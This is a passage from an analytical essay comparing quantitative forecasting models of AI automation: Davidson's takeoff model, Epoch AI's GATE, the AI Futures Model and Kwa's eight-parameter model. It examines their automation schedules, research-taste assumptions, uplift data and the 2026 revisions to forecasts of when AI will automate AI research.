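Davidson believes these growth rates are too high because the model leaves out the time it takes to deploy AI. But even with instant deployment, growth stays near its historical rate until less than ten years before the end, and most of the acceleration comes in the last two years.

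### What happens when the gap changes

A wider gap lengthens takeoff because it takes longer to cross. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also makes full automation arrive earlier, because AI reaches 20% with less compute and starts helping with research sooner. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. A gap of only two orders of magnitude would take two or three years to cross even without help from AI, since developers could cover half of it just by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run.

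The feedback also makes the date less sensitive to errors in the requirement. When Davidson raises the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP and widens the gap from three to six orders of magnitude, full automation moves from 2038 to 2050. In Cotra's model, the same millionfold increase in the requirement moves the date from 2043 to 2062. Davidson still found that the requirement has the largest effect of any input on the length of takeoff, and that the gap has the second largest.

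However, the way Davidson fills in the rest of the schedule causes a problem. The model's code calculates the compute needed for each share of tasks from only the requirement and the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap as one step and places 50% automation four steps below the requirement and 20% seven steps below. Shares below 20% lie further down at fixed distances, and the code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale. The table compares Davidson's best guess with the schedule of someone who thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute but agrees with him about the first 20%.

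| Share of tasks automated | Steps below the requirement | Best guess: gap of 10^4 | Harder final tasks: gap of 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

In the last column, the forecaster changed only their view of the hardest tasks, yet AI can do 5% of tasks with about a twelfth of the compute it needs in Davidson's best guess. Investors therefore start rapidly increasing AI spending about two and a half years earlier. When a critic rewrote the code so that the easy tasks keep their original compute requirements, takeoff in this scenario lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

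The opposite change shows the same flaw. Suppose that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs only one clever technique to do the rest, so the gap almost disappears. In Davidson's version, this delays investors' wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by only a little over a year. With the rewritten schedule, the wake-up date doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. The shape of the curve below 20% changes the forecast here by more than two years.

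Linking the two ends of the schedule seems reasonable for a forecaster who knows nothing else about the tasks, because if tasks above 20% vary greatly in difficulty, tasks below 20% probably do too. But it is the wrong assumption for a forecaster who has a specific reason to think that only the last tasks are hard.

The relationship between slow takeoff and early automation is fragile for a similar reason. It holds when only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap may also change other inputs. If takeoff is slow because organisations struggle to fit AI into their work, AI's output may also be a poor substitute for the remaining human work, and firms may refuse to pay for AI that thinks for a long time about each task. With a gap of 10^7, a σ of 0.44 in research and no trade-off between training and thinking time, the model produces a slower takeoff and later full automation.

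The median year for full automation in Davidson's random runs was 2043. That date also depends on his cautious assumption that software efficiency for training human-level AI had been doubling every 2.5 years. He said a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years. Kwa's starting rate of a fivefold gain each year is a doubling every five months, about six times as fast. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

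### How GATE turns compute into output

*GATE* calculates how fast investment will grow after the wake-up, whereas Davidson sets this in advance. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, choosing the path that gives a typical household the most welfare over time. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it showed better than earlier models how income from automation pays for new chip factories.

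GATE has three modules, which form a loop from investment to output and back. The AI development module turns spending into effective compute, with diminishing returns to research, rising costs when chip production expands quickly, and physical limits on computing. The automation module calculates the fraction of tasks automated and the number of "digital workers". The macroeconomic module combines these with human labour and capital to produce output.

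The automation schedule is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The automated fraction stays at its starting value f₀ until effective compute C passes a level C₀, then rises until C reaches T, the requirement for full automation:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 FLOP, also from Cotra. Epoch AI sets the gap between C₀ and T at 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T, which comes to about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in effective compute beyond C₀ therefore adds about 15 percentage points to f. Automating 30% of tasks takes about 1/40,000 of the compute needed to automate all of them.

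C also depends on how much compute a model uses when it runs, and a model that uses more can do tasks normally beyond its reach. With the default settings, using 100 times as much compute at runtime has the same effect as using 10 times as much in training. At most, this lets a model do tasks that would normally require about 300 times its training compute.

GATE separates automating more tasks (the extensive margin) from doing more of each automated task (the intensive margin). Training a larger AI model increases the number of tasks AI can do, and using more compute to run it adds digital workers to those tasks. Each digital worker does as much of a task as one person. Running one digital worker for a year takes about 10^15 FLOP on the easiest tasks and about 10^24 on the hardest. The 10^28 FLOP available for running AI in GATE in 2025 would therefore be enough for ten trillion digital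 workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

The planner has to divide compute between training models and running them. More training lengthens the list of tasks AI can do and reduces the compute needed to run hard tasks, but it leaves less compute for the digital workers who produce output now.

Davidson's model and GATE also treat AI research differently. The AI Futures Project's description of both as splitting AI research into tasks fits Davidson's model better than GATE. In GATE, progress in hardware and software depends on how much the planner spends on research, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend.

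### Why growth surges before full automation

With GATE's default inputs, AI raises world economic growth from its recent average of about 3% a year to roughly 6% to 60%. In the model, most of this acceleration happens at high levels of automation, over about a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

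*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth reaches 30%, which the paper calls explosive, when AI has automated about 50% to 70%. Two of the model's developers had expected the tasks that AI could not yet do to hold growth back more. Potlogea and Ho's explanation is that an economy can produce more digital workers much faster than it can produce more people.

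GATE's default inputs allow a simple calculation of how this happens. It sets σ at about 0.61 and gives labour an exponent of 0.65 in the formula for output. If digital workers are plentiful on the automated tasks and capital stays fixed, automation adds growth of

1.65 × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − f)

At 30% automation, a rise of ten percentage points a year adds 24% to annual growth, while a rise of one point a year adds 2.4%. So growth can be large while AI is still far from doing everything, but only if the automated fraction rises quickly. On the default schedule, a rise of ten points a year requires effective compute to grow 4.6-fold every year, far less than the 13-fold growth at Kwa's starting rates. At 70% automation, the same ten points would add 55%, because people have fewer tasks left and each one matters more.

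The formula also shows how much workers' ability to change jobs adds to growth. If workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force instead, the multiplier falls from 1.65 to 1, and growth in the first example falls from 24% to 14%. That is still far above the historical rate, because σ is well above zero, so the extra output from automated tasks partly compensates for the fixed supply of everything else. At σ = 0 it would not, which is the main reason GATE's forecasts differ so much from those of models with strong bottlenecks.

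Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by combining three frictions: workers could not change tasks, developers got lower returns from research, and investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive near full automation.

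These results are weakest on investment. With the default inputs, the planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, when OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was considered enormous. Adding both investor uncertainty and lower research returns to the model reduces the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference and suggest that real investors may see something the model leaves out. They also call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive.

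They take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The difference is also a reason to distrust the growth rates, including the one for 30% automation. Excess investment makes effective compute grow too fast, so f, which drives growth in the formula above, also rises too fast. The result that partial automation can produce rapid growth depends less on the exact amount of investment, as long as compute keeps growing several-fold a year.

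### Objections from reviewers

Economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it and recommended publication but questioned keeping σ constant. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, then a few years later manage or replace them. A fixed σ cannot capture such a change, and Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if one occurred. The same objection applies to Davidson's model, which also keeps σ fixed as AI advances.

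Golub also wanted more discussion of new tasks. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so AI eventually automates all of them, whereas past automation has created new kinds of work for people. Davidson suggests that users who expect many new tasks should lower σ and raise the compute requirement to cover them. But the number of new tasks depends on how long the transition takes, which the model is supposed to predict, so users would have to guess the length before running the model.

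Golub was also concerned about GATE's planner, because real companies compete and ignore some of the benefits and harms their research brings to others. GATE's optional adjustment for research returns covers only the benefits. Golub pointed out that AI could also cause political instability or loss of control over weapons, in which case companies might be investing too much. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model to study this.

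Potlogea and Ho reply to GATE's critics that the model has drawn objections from both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out the slow spread of technology and the need for robots. Some AI researchers say it is too conservative, because it omits progress in other technologies and does not let AI improve its own software without rapid growth in the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

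The simulations support that modest conclusion. But errors in both directions may not cancel out, and the objections about robots and deployment concern the years of partial automation, when GATE's most surprising result occurs. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says that the results are conditional on the inputs and are not its own forecasts. It considers the qualitative dynamics more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that the software that searches for the planner's best path can go wrong, and advises users to check surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

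### Tasks that more compute might not unlock

Both models assume that enough effective compute can automate every task they cover. Davidson's covers only cognitive tasks and leaves physical work to equipment. GATE covers all labour, so it places plumbing and programming on the same scale and treats software without a body as a full substitute for people in both. Epoch AI lists this assumption about software among the model's unrealistic features, since physical work would also require machines.

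Under this assumption, the true automation schedule in every GATE run reaches 100% of tasks, even when investors in the model believe automation might stop at 30%. With the default inputs, plentiful digital workers and fixed capital, a permanent stop at 30% would raise output to about 1.8 times its level without AI. A stop at 50% would raise it to 3.1 times, and one at 90% to about 45 times. Extra investment in capital would raise these figures, but growth would eventually fade because GATE includes no technological progress outside AI, and with a 30% limit the boom would be both small and short.

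Davidson has a partial answer for people who merely expect the last tasks to be very hard to automate. Even if full automation needs far more compute than he thinks, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or speeds up chip design may need much less, and building it would attract the investment and research to go further. He concludes that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably requires both that full automation needs a lot of compute and that the gap between the two compute requirements is narrow. This argument covers tasks that take a lot of compute to automate, but not tasks held back by something else, such as data that developers can collect only through slow physical experiments.

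The fixed order ranks tasks by how hard they are for AI, so it allows for very uneven abilities, and a task that people find easy can come last. But neither model can represent a new method that changes the ranking. If researchers found a technique that let AI do one task near the end of the order but didn't help with any other, both models would have to represent it as a jump in effective compute, which would also let AI do every earlier task.

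## One number that automates the tasks of AI research

Davidson's model and GATE treat AI research as one part of an economy. Two newer models leave out the rest of the economy and forecast how AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, has 33 parameters by Thomas Kwa's count. Kwa's own model, from February 2026, is a deliberate simplification with eight. Both measure AI capability by effective compute and use an automation schedule to convert it into the share of AI research tasks that are automated. Automating these tasks raises effective compute directly, without first making the economy richer.

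### From a coding horizon to a compute requirement

The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI that, if the company had it today, would get as much coding done with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders as the human coders would without AI.

METR's trend plots time horizons against release date, but the developers need them plotted against effective compute, because compute and research staff won't keep growing at today's rates. They simulate how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, then pair each AI system's horizon with the simulated value on its release date. They extend the resulting curve to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs to find how much effective compute that takes.

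If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling requires a 2.35-fold increase in effective compute. The seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year therefore require about a 400-fold increase. Slower or faster growth in effective compute would change the date when the horizon reaches a working year, but not the increase required.

For this conversion, the developers assumed until August 2026 that progress was as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Once AI contributes noticeably, this assumption makes each doubling seem to need less effective compute than it does. The model then adds AI's help again when it projects forward, so its dates come out too early.

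The requirement fixes the upper end of the automation schedule, which is a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of effective compute E:

f = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−k(ln E − ln E₀))), with a maximum of 100%

E₀ sets the curve's position and k sets its slope. The developers choose them so that f reaches 100% at the Automated Coder's requirement and the curve reproduces their estimate of today's coding uplift. The 1.05 makes the curve level off above 100%, so it reaches full automation at a finite level of compute. The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic, because people would then always be better than AI at some important coding tasks.

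In Davidson's schedule, making the final task harder made the easiest tasks easier. Fixing today's uplift prevents that here, but the compute required for an Automated Coder still affects how many tasks AI can do before then. Suppose AI can do a third of coding tasks now. If an Automated Coder needs 400 times today's effective compute, AI will do 79% of the tasks after a 20-fold increase. If it needs a horizon of 125 working years instead of one, it will need about 150,000 times today's effective compute, and the same 20-fold increase will take AI to only 57%. A forecaster who expects the last coding tasks to be harder must therefore also expect less help from AI in the meantime.

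### How people and AI share the coding

The next step is to work out how much coding a mix of people and AI can do. On each task, the model adds the human labour to the AI labour, which counts only once effective compute has passed the level that task requires. AI starts out somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task and gets faster as effective compute grows. The model divides both kinds of labour among the tasks in the best possible way, and combines the tasks as

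coding labour = (average over tasks of labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The default is ρ = −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1−ρ) = 1/3, against 0.67 in Davidson's model. Unlimited AI on the automated tasks multiplies coding labour by 1/(1−f)^1.5, where f is the fraction of tasks automated. Automating half the tasks multiplies it by up to 2.8, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law, and automating 90% multiplies it by up to 32, compared with 10.

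The gain in research is much smaller. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because a hundred programmers working in parallel do not finish a project a hundred times sooner than one would. A 32-fold increase therefore counts as a speedup of between five and six. The model then combines this with the computing power available for experiments, which coding labour can only partly replace, so further gains in coding matter less and less once the company is waiting for experiments to run.

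### Why research taste is a separate capability

A company that cannot run more experiments can still choose better ones. The AI Futures Project uses the term "research taste" for the ability to set research directions, select experiments and learn from them, and models it separately from the amount of experimental work. The model multiplies the two to get research progress.

The developers assume that the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own. Replacing the weakest researchers adds little, so the gain is small until AI's taste approaches that of the best researchers. The second milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI that codes as well as an Automated Coder and matches the top human researcher's taste. A company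 with this AI could do without human researchers.

After that, the pace depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose compute is fixed, coding can speed up no further, and only taste improves. If S is software efficiency, taste grows as S^m and the difficulty of further efficiency gains grows as S^β, so the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, progress speeds up without additional chips, which the developers call a taste-only singularity. If β is larger, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

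In the median case m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer. If the first took six months, the next two would take about seven and nine. But the values are uncertain, and in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations the doublings get faster. Growing compute also adds to progress, so some runs without a singularity still reach superintelligence quickly. With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three. (Eli Lifland is one of the model's developers.)

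The forecast for this later stage depends on m, and there is little evidence for it. The developers first estimated how fast AI's taste would improve by looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In August Lifland raised his estimate after seeing early results from P-Zero Research. According to the AI Futures Project, those results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff, by contrast, found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Taste in real research is probably closer to what METR tested, since researchers must choose experiments before anyone can check the answer.

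Including taste moves the model only partly away from the single-number approach of Davidson's model and GATE. Coding and taste can reach human level at different times, but both depend on effective compute, so two AI systems with the same effective compute always have the same coding ability and taste. The developers write that treating training compute as "a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught". The model could not represent a company that found a way to train taste without improving coding.

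### How the forecasts changed up to April 2026

The project's earlier model, published with AI 2027, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings, the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller effect of partial automation, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute.

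The shape of the partial automation schedule matters a lot. In the old model, an AI halfway to the milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, gave half the uplift on a logarithmic scale. The new schedule gives much less uplift at that point. About half of this difference came from a programming error in the old model and half from the choice of curve. The old model also did not account for software progress becoming harder, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever.

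In December, Lifland's run of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible data shortage, and put a 10% chance on a date after 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for an Automated Coder to mid-2028 by April 2026. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though nobody had made a new measurement of the horizon needed. If the doubling time stays at four months, this second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

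A far more important parameter is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute, and below 1 the trend is superexponential. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

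The date can be this late because the required time horizon can be so long. Lifland's median for it was about 125 years of work. On a steady trend, reaching that takes 5.4 more doublings than reaching Kokotajlo's three years, and compute is growing more slowly by the last of them. If each doubling is easier than the one before, the horizon passes 125 years soon after it passes three. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle how long it must be, so he removed it from his model.

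### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa assumes directly that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. He then uses two equations. The first gives the growth of software efficiency S:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers and C the computing power. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−f) researchers. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute add to research, and β sets how quickly further improvement gets harder, as in the AI Futures Model. The second equation is the automation schedule:

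f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(CS) − ln E_half)))

CS is effective compute, and E_half is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks in AI research. The slope v is Kwa's automation velocity. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50% to 73%, so a larger 1/v means slower automation.

Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1, and because it matches his intuition that once AI does well over half the work, each further step removes a constant proportion of what remains. Tadepalli assumes the same for each doubling of the horizon. When AI does nearly all the work, each step leaves people with about 37% of the work they had before. The speedup under Amdahl's law, 1/(1−f), therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps.

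Several of his assumptions are deliberately cautious. One task cannot substitute for another, f approaches 100% without ever reaching it, and the horizon never grows superexponentially. He also does not model taste as a separate skill, because he sees its early form as continuous with the planning involved in coding and ignores its later form. Ignoring the later form limits the model to the period before AI surpasses the best researchers.

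Kwa's assumption that labour and compute substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1 works in the other direction, because it implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Project rules that out by setting the elasticity slightly lower, at about 0.87. Kwa finds unlimited progress less absurd than his critics do, and argues that the choice hardly matters as long as the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold.

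The choice of ceiling matters. If both schedules had the same slope, the AI Futures curve would go from 50% to 100% in 3.1 steps, while Kwa's would go from 50% to 96%. Human researchers in Kwa's model would then be 23 times as productive as without AI, but still necessary. Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, which is true, but a ceiling of exactly 100% is also a modeling choice.

### From 50% to 99% automation

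On the logistic scale, going from 50% to a share f takes ln(f/(1−f)) steps, so reaching 99% takes ln 99, or 4.6 steps. Each step requires effective compute to grow by 1/v natural-log units, and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At 13-fold annual growth, effective compute gains ln 13 = 2.56 units a year, so the 4.6 steps take 2.7 to 7.5 years before accounting for feedback.

| Share of AI research automated | Steps from 50% | Speedup, 1/(1−f) | Years at 1/v = 1.5 | Years at 1/v = 2.85 | Years at 1/v = 4.2 |
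|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

The middle column uses the midpoint of Kwa's range. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute on the fastest schedule and 240 million times as much on the slowest.

The middle of Kwa's range for AI's share of the work in January 2026 is 37.5%. Starting there adds half a step, and the midpoint schedule then reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. Kwa's simulations draw every parameter from a range and include feedback, and their median is in 2032.

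Other forces outweigh the feedback from automation, so it doesn't bring the date forward. At the midpoints of his ranges, growing compute raises the rate of software progress by about 66% a year, extra staff by 15%, and automation by 7% at first and up to 19% near the end. Rising difficulty lowers it by about 105%. So software progress slows a little each year, even with automation, and from 2030 compute grows more slowly too. This fits Kwa's simulations, in which software efficiency grows very fast but less than exponentially.

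Even so, most of Kwa's runs give 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, without full automation or superhuman taste. The date depends mainly on β and 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 gives 2034, and 1/v must exceed 3.6, a 37-fold gain in efficiency for one step, to push the median into 2036. A date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it deliberately.

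That conclusion is too strong for a model with one curve. A developer of the AI Futures Model said Kwa's model gave implausibly high confidence in 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa answered that his overall views were more uncertain than the simulations. Varying the parameters doesn't show what would happen if the last tenth of research were much harder than the logistic curve allows, as in the uneven profile above. Kwa also couldn't test his model on earlier years, because AI had automated too little research before 2025.

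### Can uplift data fix the schedule?

Kwa argued that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the forecasts much more than time horizons do. The developer who had questioned his confidence doubted this, and Kwa answered with a calculation that uses one of the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

Kwa took the project's median coding uplift at the start of 2026 to be 1.6, which implies f = 37.5% under Amdahl's law. If f was at most 20% a year earlier, it rose by at least 0.88 steps in that year. At that slope, AI would do 95% of AI research by the time its horizon reached 14 years, compared with 125 years in Lifland's forecast. Kwa concluded that the Automated Coder should arrive before about 2045, and that the evidence already counted against the latest dates.

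The argument sets a minimum slope, which is useful for challenging a forecast of 2049 but harder to turn into an estimate. The developer replied that the median should have been 1.8, which alone makes the slope a third steeper. If AI did 10% of the work at the start of 2025 instead of 20%, the slope nearly doubles. An error of a few hours a week in estimating how much time AI saves people can produce that difference, because the logistic scale magnifies differences between small shares.

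Converting the slope into 1/v also requires a growth rate for effective compute. Kwa's calculation used 45-fold growth over the year, which gives a 1/v of about 4.3, just outside his own range. The 13-fold annual growth in his model would give 2.9. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year from here, the same uplift data implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes 7.8 years using the first value of 1/v, or 5.2 years using the second.

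The developer's main objection was that too little was known about current uplift, its trend, or whether a logistic curve translates f into uplift correctly. Kwa agreed that the last question was still open. The early, easy part of the curve can be measured now, but nobody knows whether later tasks will be as easy to automate. Both thought uplift might be the better guide by the end of 2026.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project made coding uplift their preferred way to set the Automated Coder's requirement, ahead of the time horizon and the leading AI company's revenue (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The full model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to set the schedule, then finds the level of effective compute at which AI could replace the coders.

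They also give a version simple enough to do by hand, which assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's settings are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

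| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The forecast barely depends on the level that counts as an Automated Coder, which is this measure's main advantage over the time horizon. It depends much more on today's uplift, and estimates of that vary widely. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR believes those figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Under Amdahl's law, these figures imply that AI does between 4%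 and 75% of the work.

The growth rate is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's survey figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. However, the first figure is a median among staff chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The developers lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newer Claude model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five months, deferring to colleagues.

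Evidence that doesn't come from surveys is scarce. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool whose code is public, and had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer working alone. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's changes for the day added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or different things.

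A known speedup in coding also doesn't determine the speedup in research. Kwa's July note shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed relationship between the two. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast. If nothing can substitute for the other work, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If extra code can partly substitute for it, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, research goes 3.2 times as fast. A survey of how much faster people code can't distinguish between these cases.

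All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and the developers concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also share the same projections of compute and staff. Brendan Halstead, a third developer, worries that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill and then hold back uplift. The AI Futures Project's uplift trend cannot show this in advance.

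In August, the three developers' forecasts still differed by more than two years. All of the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median for the Automated Coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

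### The November revision

Those forecasts held for less than three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's November estimate that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, and calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

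All the developers now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave that milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median, as thezvi quotes him, was about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Labour is only one input to research, so a 1.7-fold speedup of progress takes far more than a 1.7-fold rise in each researcher's output. In Kwa's equations, AI speeds up software research by a factor of (1/(1−f))^α, where f is the share of the work AI does and α is at most 0.35. A speedup of 1.7 therefore requires researchers to be at least 4.5 times as productive, which means that AI does at least 78% of the work. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, f would have reached about 56% by November and the speedup would have been 1.2. Only the fastest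 schedule, starting from the highest share, reaches 80%. METR's estimate is therefore as hard to reconcile with the simple model as with the complicated one.

Lifland and colleagues responded in two ways. The first was to extrapolate several trends separately:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
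| Rise in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The last row shows the second response, which was to keep the model and its parameter ranges but discard every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher then moved earlier, to February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because that speedup implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

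Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from new data if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But an observation to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that its structure is wrong. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 passes the filter, and those runs combine extreme values of several parameters. The February date therefore comes from parameter combinations that nobody had reason to examine closely. The developers looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. The separate extrapolations are cruder, but they don't depend on those combinations, and most of them give the second half of 2027 or later.

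They do depend on METR's report, as does the whole revision. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and argues that people should have revised their forecasts earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting acceleration for months. thezvi still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers the developers' new baseline an overreaction.

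Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's staff could hand to AI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implies. His data come from a different company and measure single tasks, so they don't directly contradict a speedup at Anthropic. But they are evidence against treating that speedup as proof that AI can take over long projects.

If the total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be a speedup of about 1.2. The midpoints of Kwa's ranges give the same speedup for November, and neither model would need replacing. The evidence that Anthropic withheld might show whether the true acceleration is near that low end. According to Mother Jones, Cotra has called for much more and better concrete evidence.

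## Economists' task models and the work that stays human

The forecasts described so far all start from a measure of AI, such as effective compute, a time horizon, or how much AI speeds up an AI company's staff. Growth economists usually start from the tasks in the economy, and ask what it costs to have a person or a machine do each one and how much of the economy's income goes to it. In the most detailed recent example, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and use the result to project growth under AI.

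### The case for leaving out a capability number

The strongest argument comes from the history of computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s but, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, nobody is 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and computers did not change that. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) asks what people in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. A forecaster who measured capability by computing power and expected growth to follow it could have predicted fifty years of computing power correctly and still been wrong about growth.

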